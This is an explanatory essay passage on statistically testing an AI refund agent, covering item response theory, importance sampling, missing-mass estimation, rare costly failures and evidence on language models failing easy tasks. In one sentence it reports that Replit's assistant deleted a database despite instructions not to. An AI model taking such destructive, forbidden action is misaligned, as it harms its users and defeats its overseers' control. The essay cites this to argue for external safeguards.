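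The refund agent, like a bridge, can fail in several ways, but it has no fixed strength. It can fail on a dispute that it resolved an hour earlier, so inferring success on easy tasks from success on hard ones requires a probabilistic model.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, is such a model. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the difference between the test-taker's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

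P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) starts from this formula to measure how well language models mark exam answers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 95% at three units and 99.3% at five.

Here a success on a hard task provides much more information about easy tasks than it would under monotonicity alone. If all hard disputes are equally difficult, ten clean trials put the agent's success rate on them at 74% or more, which corresponds to an advantage of at least 1.05 units. If the retailer also somehow knows that small refunds are three units easier, the agent's advantage on those is at least 4.05 units, and its failure rate is at most 1.7%. To show that directly, the retailer would need 174 small refunds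 without a failure.

Suppose also that large refunds are two units easier than disputes, which limits their failure rate to 4.5%. Refunds and disputes together then contribute at most 3.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Account closures are untested and could still fail every time, so they contribute at most 5 more points. The bound for the whole month falls from 30% to 8.4%, still based on ten trials, and most of it comes from closures.

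Another reason not to spend every trial on easy work is that a task tells a tester most about an agent's ability when its difficulty is close to that ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes. In the Rasch model, the information from one trial is P × (1 − P), where P is the agent's probability of success. A trial of a task that the agent completes half the time therefore provides about 25 times as much information as a trial of one that it completes 99% of the time.

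All of this depends on the size of the gaps, and ten outcomes from one agent can't show how large they are. Researchers estimate difficulties by giving the same tasks to many models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) fits the Rasch model this way, with language models in place of pupils. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) says that counting how many models fail a task is not enough, because it also matters how capable those models are. It therefore recommends including models with a wide range of abilities. The retailer could run several other agents on the same refunds and disputes, but it would then have to assume that the same tasks are difficult for its own agent.

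The Rasch model also assumes monotonicity, since every success curve has the same shape and no two curves cross. A common extension gives each task a second number, its discrimination a, and replaces θ − b with a × (θ − b). When a is low, the curve is nearly flat, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that even some very able models fail. For example, one task might have difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and an easier one difficulty −1 and discrimination 0.3. A weak agent with ability −1 succeeds on the harder task 12% of the time and on the easier one 50% of the time. An agent with ability 3 does worse on the easier task, succeeding 77% of the time compared with 99.8% on the harder one.

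The retailer could plausibly have flat curves. If the payment system times out on one in fifty small refunds, whatever the agent does, the failure rate for small refunds can't fall below 2%. The calculation above would have put it at 1.7% or less.

### Tasks that are hard in different ways

A dispute usually comes with a long file, because both sides have written several times. The customer with the broken mug may have sent one line and no order number. The refund involves less money and fewer contradictions than the dispute, but the agent has to find out what the customer bought, so neither task is easier in every respect.

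Engineers face the same problem when they simulate a flood or a reactor vessel with several uncertain inputs. *Accelerated Monte Carlo estimation of exceedance probabilities under monotonicity constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) assumes that making any one input more favourable never makes the outcome worse. A safe result then guarantees safety for every case that is at least as favourable on all the inputs, so the failure probability is at most 1 minus the share of cases covered by that guarantee. The result doesn't settle whether a case that is better on four inputs but slightly worse on the fifth is safe.

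That share shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. Suppose a test case is harder than 90% of production tasks on each of five independent dimensions. Only 0.9^5, or 59%, of production tasks are easier on all five. With ten dimensions, the share is 35%. Bousquet's simulations always give the same output for the same input, whereas the agent's ten successes only bound its failure rate at 26% for the tasks they cover. With five dimensions, the overall bound would be 0.59 × 26% + 0.41 × 100%, or 56%. It would be lower if tasks that are easy on one dimension were usually easy on the others.

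Where monotonicity holds, it can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Bousquet cites a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand well by random simulation takes at least 100,000 runs. The monotone method needs fewer because it picks each new case from those still undecided, then removes every case that the result settles. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) adds that such bounds do not require full monotonicity, as long as the border between safe and unsafe cases respects the ordering. For the retailer, testing a small refund with an empty file would add more coverage than testing an eleventh dispute with a thick file, which would add little.

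HIP-LLM links kinds of task more loosely. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues group related kinds into domains. Results for one kind can raise or lower the estimates for others in the same domain, but they don't change the estimates in other domains. Coding and law are separate domains because they draw on different skills. The retailer might put refunds and disputes in one domain and closures in another, but that grouping would be its own judgement, and ten disputes can't test it.

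### Over-sampling hard cases and correcting for it

A tester who distrusts monotonicity can still concentrate on hard cases by using importance sampling, as long as the test includes some of every kind of production case. As Zhao describes it, the tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in production, then weights each outcome by the case's probability in production divided by its probability in the test.

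Suppose the retailer runs 400 trials, with 100 requests drawn at random from each stratum, and gets these invented results:

| Kind of request | Share of production | Failures in 100 trials | Weight of each outcome | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 70% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.70 points |
| Large refunds | 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 points |
| Hard disputes | 5% | 12 | 0.2 | 0.60 points |
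| Account closures | 5% | 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 points |

The agent failed 18 of 400 trials, a raw failure rate of 4.5%. After weighting, the estimated failure rate in production is 1.85%. The single failure on a small refund contributes more to this estimate than all twelve failures on disputes combined.

A random sample of 400 requests would have contained about seven failures on average, so the deliberate sample gives the retailer's engineers more than twice as many to learn from. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) applied the idea to neural networks and found 5 to 30 times as many wrong predictions as an existing sampling method did with the same number of tests. The two methods' accuracy estimates were similar. *DeepSample* (2024) also aims both to find many failures and to produce an unbiased estimate with as little random error as possible.

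The two aims can conflict. In the retailer's example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.77 percentage points, against 0.67 for a random sample of the same size, because each small-refund trial has so much weight in the estimate. The standard error is smallest when the number of trials in each stratum is proportional to its share of production times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For these failure rates, the best allocation is about 228 small refunds, 91 large refunds, 53 disputes and 28 closures, which reduces the standard error to 0.61 points. The retailer would need rough failure rates beforehand to calculate this allocation.

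A test with no failures is also weaker evidence of reliability when the sample leans towards hard cases. If all 400 trials had succeeded, a random sample would have given an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. With 100 trials in each stratum, the bound is 2.1%, because the agent might fail only on small refunds, which make up 70% of the work but only a quarter of the test.

Reweighting works only if the tester knows how often each kind of case occurs in production and every case that can occur there has some chance of being selected for the test. If disputes were actually 10% of requests and small refunds 65%, the estimated failure rate from the same 18 failures would be 2.4% instead of 1.85%. The original test of ten disputes fails the second condition because small refunds had no chance of selection, so their weight would be 0.70 divided by zero. Ordinary disputes had no chance either,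 because the staff picked the hardest ones.

Sometimes a company's existing test cases don't match the mix of work in production. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests sorting the cases into classes and weighting each class by its expected frequency in use. This corrects the balance between classes but not differences within a class, such as when the small refunds in the old test cases differ from the ones customers request now. It also can't help with a class that has no test cases.

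### Kinds of task that nobody has sampled

Each of the retailer's four strata contains many kinds of request. Small refunds, for example, might include gift cards, split payments and orders that somebody else collected. A tester who works from a list of known kinds needs to know roughly how much of the work the list leaves out.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Draw n requests at random from production, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next request is of a new kind is

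number of kinds seen exactly once / n

Suppose the retailer reads 200 random requests and finds 31 kinds, 12 of which occur only once. The estimate is that 12/200, or 6%, of all requests are of kinds not on the list, which would be about 600 requests a month.

If we set aside one of the 200 requests at random, its kind will be missing from the other 199 when it is the only request of its kind. The chance of picking such a request is 12 in 200. Strictly, the estimate therefore describes a sample of 199 requests, but the difference between 199 and 200 hardly matters.

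Random error matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that in the worst case the estimate's mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of requests. For 200 requests, the typical error is about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 6% estimate. For 2,000 requests, it would be under 2 points. Relative error can be a problem even in large samples. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 as the sample grows, although it does for certain distributions with a long tail of rare kinds.

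The retailer may also want to know how many new kinds of request to expect. An extension called the Good-Toulmin estimator can estimate this, but *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that it can become unstable once the new sample is larger than the old one. From 200 requests, the retailer could forecast the number of new kinds among the next 200, but a forecast for the month's 10,000 could be unstable because it would cover fifty times as many requests as the sample.

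The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the work. If "gift card" and "expired gift card" count as separate kinds of request, more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. A sensible division separates requests that could plausibly fail for different reasons. The estimate covers only how often new kinds turn up, not how often the agent fails on them or how much harm those failures do.

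If the retailer had drawn its 400 test cases only from the 31 kinds of request on its list, the other 6% of requests could not have been selected. Without monotonicity, the agent could fail on all of them, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.94 × 1.85% + 6%, or 7.7%, before allowing for random error. Drawing the cases from the live queue instead removes this gap, because unlisted kinds then appear in the test about as often as in production. A rare kind may still not appear at all. A random test of 59 requests, enough for a 5% bound on the overall failure rate, has a 94% chance of missing any given kind that makes up one request in a thousand.

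## Rare and costly failures

A test can miss a rare failure even if its cases are drawn from exactly the right mix of work. Suppose the refund agent fails at random on one request in 1,000. Ten trials have a 1% chance of including a failure, but the retailer should expect ten failures in a month of 10,000 requests. The retailer would need to run 693 trials to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

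*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single run can miss. The researchers gave five small language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safety training. When each model answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

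Those percentages may be too high, because another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of safe requests would have at least one answer marked harmful. A test for rare failures needs a way of identifying them that is wrong less often than the agent fails.

### Frequency and cost

So far every failure has counted the same. Suppose instead that the refund agent makes two kinds of mistake. It often overpays by $20, and very occasionally it sends a whole batch of refunds to the wrong accounts, which costs $50,000. The expected loss is the probability of each mistake multiplied by its cost:

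| Mistake | Frequency | Cost of one | Cost per request | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overpayment | 2% | $20 | $0.40 | $4,000 |
| Misdirected batch | 1 in 5,000 | $50,000 | $10.00 | $100,000 |

The misdirected batches are 1% of the failures but cause 96% of the loss. A test of 299 random requests would find about six small overpayments and have a 94% chance of missing the batches. If it missed them, the tester would estimate the expected loss at around $0.40 per request, when it is $10.40.

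In the other 6% of tests, a misdirected batch appears and the estimate is at least $167. The sample mean is unbiased, meaning that over many tests the estimates average out to the true value. But the retailer runs only one test, which will usually give a figure that is far too low.

Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare events make up much of the total. Suppose that failures costing $100 occur once in 100 requests, failures costing $1,000 once in 1,000, and so on up to $100,000. Each of the four kinds adds an average of $1 per request, for a total of $4. A test of 300 requests will probably include a $100 failure but has only a 26% chance of including a $1,000 one, so its estimate will usually be about $1, a quarter of the true loss. Each tenfold increase in the size of the test adds roughly another dollar to the usual estimate. If the cost instead doubled at each step,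 to $200, $400 and $800, the $100 failures would account for 80% of the loss, and a small test would estimate it fairly well.

A clean record doesn't help much either when failures are this expensive. After 299 successes, the failure rate could still be 1%, and if each failure cost $50,000, the expected loss would be $500 per request. Bringing that worst case down to $1 would take about 150,000 trials without a failure. These averages understate the risk for a firm that would go bankrupt after a single $50,000 loss.

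### Counting faults

Developers often also cite the faults they have found and repaired as evidence of reliability. The number of repairs means little, because about a third of the faults in Adams's IBM study would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from removing a few frequently triggered faults early.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 after 130. The mean time had grown less than fourfold, while the total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. A repair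 can also introduce a new fault, and in some large systems further repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good.

Still, a rate of once in 5,000 years applies to one copy of the program. Among 10,000 copies, the same fault causes about two failures a year. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. If the retailer's supplier reports fixing a hundred faults in the refund agent, the manager needs to know how often each would have caused a failure in the retailer's own work, and how much damage it would have done.

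### The limits of testing

The more damage a failure can do, the rarer it has to be, and at some point no feasible test is long enough to show that it is rare enough. Two papers from 1993 worked this out for software in aircraft, nuclear plants and similar systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure has to be

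10 hours / 10^−9 = 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years

A tester who runs one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. One failure is too little data for a confident estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Butler and Finelli also examine ways to shorten the test. In one, a tester repairs each fault as it appears, records how the failure rate falls, and extrapolates the trend. In an experiment they cite, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the failure rate would reach the level the flight system needs after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, just finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

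Redundancy looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently, which is hard to show. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, so it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in 10^12. Now suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together only about once in several billion hours. But if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still not show a joint failure. Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independent versions would produce. A retailer that uses one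 language model to check another should expect something similar, since an order record that misleads one may well mislead both.

By the same calculation, testing is still practical for systems that act rarely and can be run quickly in tests. Software that receives one input a day in use, but needs only a tenth of a second per input in testing, would take 1.3 years to test to the same standard. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems qualify, because systems that act rarely usually need longer for each input and somebody still has to judge every output.

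Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same limit with Bayesian inference. They start from a prior that stands for complete ignorance of the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is 50%, so after any failure-free period, the software has an even chance of getting through another of the same length. (The uniform prior used earlier for the ten disputes gives nearly the same answer, 52% for ten more.) Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

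### What else could count as evidence

Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from very many copies already in use, and the retailer wants evidence before launch.

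Littlewood and Strigini would accept several other kinds of evidence. A developer may have a record of building similar systems that turned out to be reliable enough. Under a uniform prior, five such successes still leave a 1 in 7 chance that the next system falls short of the standard. The calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure similarity between programs. A mathematical proof can show that a design has certain properties, but it can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description rather than the product in its surroundings. A simple design, or a small change to a trusted one, also gives some reassurance.

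They think an assessor should combine all of this with the test results, preferably in an explicit Bayesian calculation. Confidence then rises, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the most demanding requirements call for. Butler and Finelli, who are more pessimistic, hold that a choice between methods of building systems that must be this reliable has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

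Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but those tests raised doubts about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the automatic check recognises every failure. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other people had read into their work. How much a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

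A retailer could realistically test an ordinary refund agent for rare failures. Showing that it misdirects a batch less than once in 5,000 requests would take about 15,000 trials without a misdirected batch, or six weeks' worth of requests. But if a failure could cost $50 million, the retailer would need 150 million clean trials, or 1,250 years' worth of requests, to show that such failures cost less than $1 per request on average.

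### Forecasting from near misses

These arguments treat each trial as a plain success or failure. A language model often provides more information than that, because it chooses its words at random according to probabilities that researchers can sometimes read off. They can then tell that a harmless answer had, say, a one-in-10,000 chance of being a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that the test never produced:

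1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate, for each one, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the sample.

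The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For one broad family of distributions, the far tail is nearly a straight line on this plot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in a sample of 1,000 queries the riskiest 1% have failure probabilities of at least 10^−6 and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer, to 2.67 and then 1.78. So the worst of 100,000 queries should have a failure probability of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, even though the worst query in the sample had one of only about 0.01%.

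Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

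A factor of ten is a wide margin for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, though it is far better than knowing nothing about failures that the test didn't produce. For most of the misuse forecasts, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes a lot of sampling. The method also assumes that queries after deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

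Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one specific sentence, and used results from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks among the remaining 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was fairly easy. The second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. The queries were also rewordings of 309 originals and were split at random, so nearly every query in the second group would have had a rewording of the same original in the first.

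In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic prompts from real users and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but errors in the same direction for every model are hard to attribute to chance.

They give two explanations. The tail may be heavier than the straight line assumes, so risk rises faster than the highest test scores suggest, or the sample may lack a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. In an artificial game in which a model had to keep a password secret, they made 0.32% of the prompts especially effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If a model's behaviour on common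 prompts is little guide to its behaviour on rare ones, forecasts based on the common ones will fail. The unlisted 6% of the retailer's requests poses the same difficulty.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may not become safer to the same degree.

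To use any of this, a retailer would need a score for near misses, such as the probability that the agent picks the wrong account. If the supplier doesn't disclose the model's probabilities, the retailer can get that score only by running each request many times.

### Making rare failures common

In rare-event simulation, testers instead make failures more frequent on purpose, then correct for the increase. The retailer could use importance sampling to over-represent hard disputes, but testers can also use it to over-represent certain answers to the same request. Angell and colleagues make harmful answers common by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations, which creates an unsafe version of the model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version they sample from.

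For example, suppose 200 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and those 200 answers' weights average 1/4,000. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

In their experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is least reliable for the rarest failures, because they checked the method against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, too few to measure anything much rarer than one in 10,000. An estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a request, because harmless-looking rewordings sometimes changed the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude.

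The retailer could not easily copy this method, because it requires access to the model's weights and the experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. To test an agent, the retailer would also have to simulate the customer and the payment system over many steps. Schwarzer and Niekum object that the approach deliberately produces many failures, which could itself be dangerous if the failures are severe. An unsafe refund agent should not have access to real accounts.

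### Limiting the damage

Limiting the harm a failure can do may be easier than proving that failures are rare. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on an unprovable failure rate. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants, under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A plant that needed more safety than that would have to get it from separate mechanisms.

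The retailer could have its bank cap the agent's refunds at $500 a day. If that limits the damage from a misdirected batch to $500, the one-in-5,000 failure adds an average of $0.10 to the cost of each request instead of $10. The worst-case average loss after 299 clean trials also falls from $500 per request to $5. Without the cap, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean trials to rule out an average loss above $5 per request.

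The cap on payments has to hold when the agent fails, so it can't just be an instruction to the agent. Replit's assistant deleted a database despite instructions not to. The cap also has to apply to the day's total, because an agent that can repeat a $500 mistake a hundred times can still lose $50,000. And it doesn't limit the harm from closing the wrong customer's account.

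## Whether success on hard cases predicts success on easy ones

A cap on payments limits the loss from a misdirected batch. But most of the refund agent's monthly work would be 7,000 small refunds, and the retailer hasn't tested it on any of these. The manager relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the agent fails no more often on easy cases than on hard ones. On its own, this only extends the 26% upper bound on the failure rate from hard disputes to small refunds. The manager believes the rate is much lower, since anyone who has watched the agent sort out a half-delivered order would expect it to mishandle fewer than one in a hundred refunds for broken mugs.

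There is fairly good evidence that AI systems fail less often on easy tasks than on hard ones, but hardly any that a system able to do hard tasks almost never fails on easy ones. This evidence comes from language models answering self-contained questions, so it applies only indirectly to agents, which are built on such models.

### Accuracy at different levels of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reformatted text. The researchers put each kind of question in 15 wordings. For most kinds of task, they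 ranked the questions by features such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then used a study of human participants to convert these features into a difficulty score, the percentage of people they would expect to fail. Turning "efe" into "fee" scores 18, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

This ranking doesn't depend on the models' own results, so the experiment could have refuted monotonicity. On average, the results were consistent with monotonicity. Accuracy fell noticeably as questions got harder, and the correlation was strong everywhere except for BLOOM models on addition.

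Yet no family of models had a level of difficulty below which errors stopped. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 came closest to an exception, with almost perfect results on easy science questions. But compared with GPT-3.5, it had improved mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Someone who followed only the hard questions would have wrongly assumed that errors on easy ones were disappearing too. The newer models also left fewer questions unanswered and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible. An agent may act on such an answer, for example by sending money, before anyone notices the error.

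The easy and hard questions in that study were separate, so an easy one could have been tricky in a way the hard ones weren't. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed most of that doubt in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* by pairing the questions. They took 732 easy problems in maths, coding and following instructions, and extended each into a harder one that needs all the same steps and at least one more. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms John has in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

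All 19 models in their main results did better on the easy questions than on the hard ones in all three fields, which makes 57 comparisons without an exception. The researchers also calculated how likely a model is to answer the easy question correctly given that it has answered the harder version correctly. These are the figures for GPT-4 Turbo, which had the best average:

| Field | Hard questions | Easy questions | Easy questions, given success on the harder version |
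|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Following instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Coding | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |

Success on the harder version is evidence of success on the easy one, since the last column is higher than the one before it in every row (and was for every other model). In maths, however, the difference is only 0.6 percentage points. After solving a harder version of the same problem, GPT-4 Turbo would still fail about one in 31 easy maths questions and one in eight easy coding questions. Some of these failures are due to chance, because a model that gets a question right nine times in ten will still fail it one time in ten, regardless of how it does on other questions.

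These pairs are about as favourable to the manager as an experiment can be. A dispute that ends in a payment includes the payment steps of a small refund. But the request from the mug customer who gives no order number is not a dispute with some steps removed.

### Looking for an error-free region

When a model is marked wrong on an easy question, the fault may lie in the question or the answer key. If a model scores 95% on primary-school arithmetic, for example, the other 5% could be questions with wrong answers in the key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 15 older benchmarks that developers had mostly stopped using to measure progress because scores were so high. They gave the questions to several leading models of the time and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They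 removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, corrected wrong answers in the key, and called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks.

The benchmarks had many faults. The researchers deleted 310 of the 3,062 questions in the 14 text benchmarks and corrected the answers to another 26. They also deleted 352 of the 600 questions in the 15th benchmark, which asks about pictures. On most of the benchmarks, these faults explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. A retailer that tested its agent on small refunds could have the same problem, because an ambiguous refund policy would make some correct decisions look like errors.

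The models still made real errors after the cleaning. On most of the platinum benchmarks, no model tested in early 2025 got every question right. In one question, someone couldn't find a spoon, stirred their coffee with a pen, and regretted it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, didn't work out that "it" was the coffee.

Vendrow and colleagues propose to describe a model by its "reliability frontier", the hardest benchmark it completes without error. A model with a perfect score could still fail sometimes, because the cleaned benchmarks contain only 100 to 274 questions. By the formula for a clean record, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% for the smallest benchmark and 1.1% for the largest. The cleaning may also have missed questions whose listed answer is wrong, if every model happened to give that same answer.

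For some tasks a tester can avoid sampling altogether and try every small case. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, does this with a measure called the zero-error horizon. Give each problem a size n, such as the length of a string or the larger of two numbers to multiply. The horizon is then

max { n : the model answers every problem of size n or smaller correctly }

The prompt stays fixed, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so each problem has one definite outcome. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without a calculator or any other tool, Sato found these horizons:

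| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | An error just beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two whole numbers | Larger number | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s | Length | 4 | 11000 has an odd number |
| Deciding whether brackets are balanced | Length | 10 | An 11-character string is balanced |
| Finding how many colours a network needs so that no two linked points match | Number of points | 4 | A five-point network needs three (correct: two) |

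Asking for only the number was roughly like asking for mental arithmetic, and few people could multiply 127 by 82 in their heads. The other errors are stranger, because anyone can count the 1s in 11000, and a string with an odd number of brackets can't balance.

The evidence inside the horizon is unusually strong because the test covers every case. GPT-5.2 got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products right, so the result needs no confidence bound. But it holds only for that prompt. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B had a multiplication horizon of 15 with one wording and 12 with another.

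The horizon is also a strict measure, because a single mistake sets it and later successes don't count. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of the products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. GPT-5.2 may well get the great majority of three-digit products right. Sato therefore recommends the horizon as an alarm and accepts that it is less stable than accuracy. The retailer can't compute a horizon for its agent, because it can't list every possible small refund. But it can still learn from the finding that a model able to write a fluid-dynamics simulation (Sato's comparison) can make its first error at a size nobody would have thought to check.

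### Why easy tasks go wrong

One explanation is that people and models find different things easy. Qwen2.5-1.5B multiplied every pair of numbers up to 20 correctly, including 19 × 17, but answered 42 to 1 × 21, which people would rank among the easiest products in the set. Sato suggests that the model had memorised most of the multiplication table without learning the rule, so its gaps fell more or less at random. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy correlated modestly (0.27) with how often the material appears in a large collection of web text. In the largest model, the correlation was 0.04, and the bigger models' wrong answers looked more like errors in carrying a digit.

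If that account is right, assuming monotonicity should be safer where a model has learned a general procedure and riskier where it relies on having seen similar cases. A retailer could only guess which of its requests resemble common ones.

A model may also make a consistent error on one narrow kind of question. Several of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested named the first event over 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. Harder reading questions would reveal this error only if they took the same form. A refund agent might similarly refund the first item in an order whenever the customer complains about the second, and testing it on ten disputes about whole orders wouldn't reveal the problem.

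Yang and colleagues found that irrelevant information also sometimes led GPT-4 to fail an easy question after solving the harder one. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured the effect of irrelevant information in a much larger experiment, using 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had one version with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, and one without. The passage looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which gave 45,402 graded answers.

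The misleading passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it, the worst by 27 points, and the other gained 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Accuracy fell most on problems that the models rated as easy. On average, the models also rated a problem as easier when it contained the passage, even though they got it wrong more often.

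The models themselves rated which problems were easy, and those problems are not easy in the retailer's sense. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. If the models already failed most of the problems they rated as hard, they had fewer correct answers to lose on them. The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and covers one academic field. Another language model graded the answers, though a second model agreed with 97.6% of the grades it rechecked.

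Still, customers who want a $12 refund do write at length about irrelevant things. The files of the ten disputes probably contained plenty of irrelevant material too, so the retailer's test may have covered this one hazard by accident. But it would be unwise to let the agent decide which requests are easy enough to handle alone, given how the models in this experiment rated the problems that misled them.

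### What difficulty does predict

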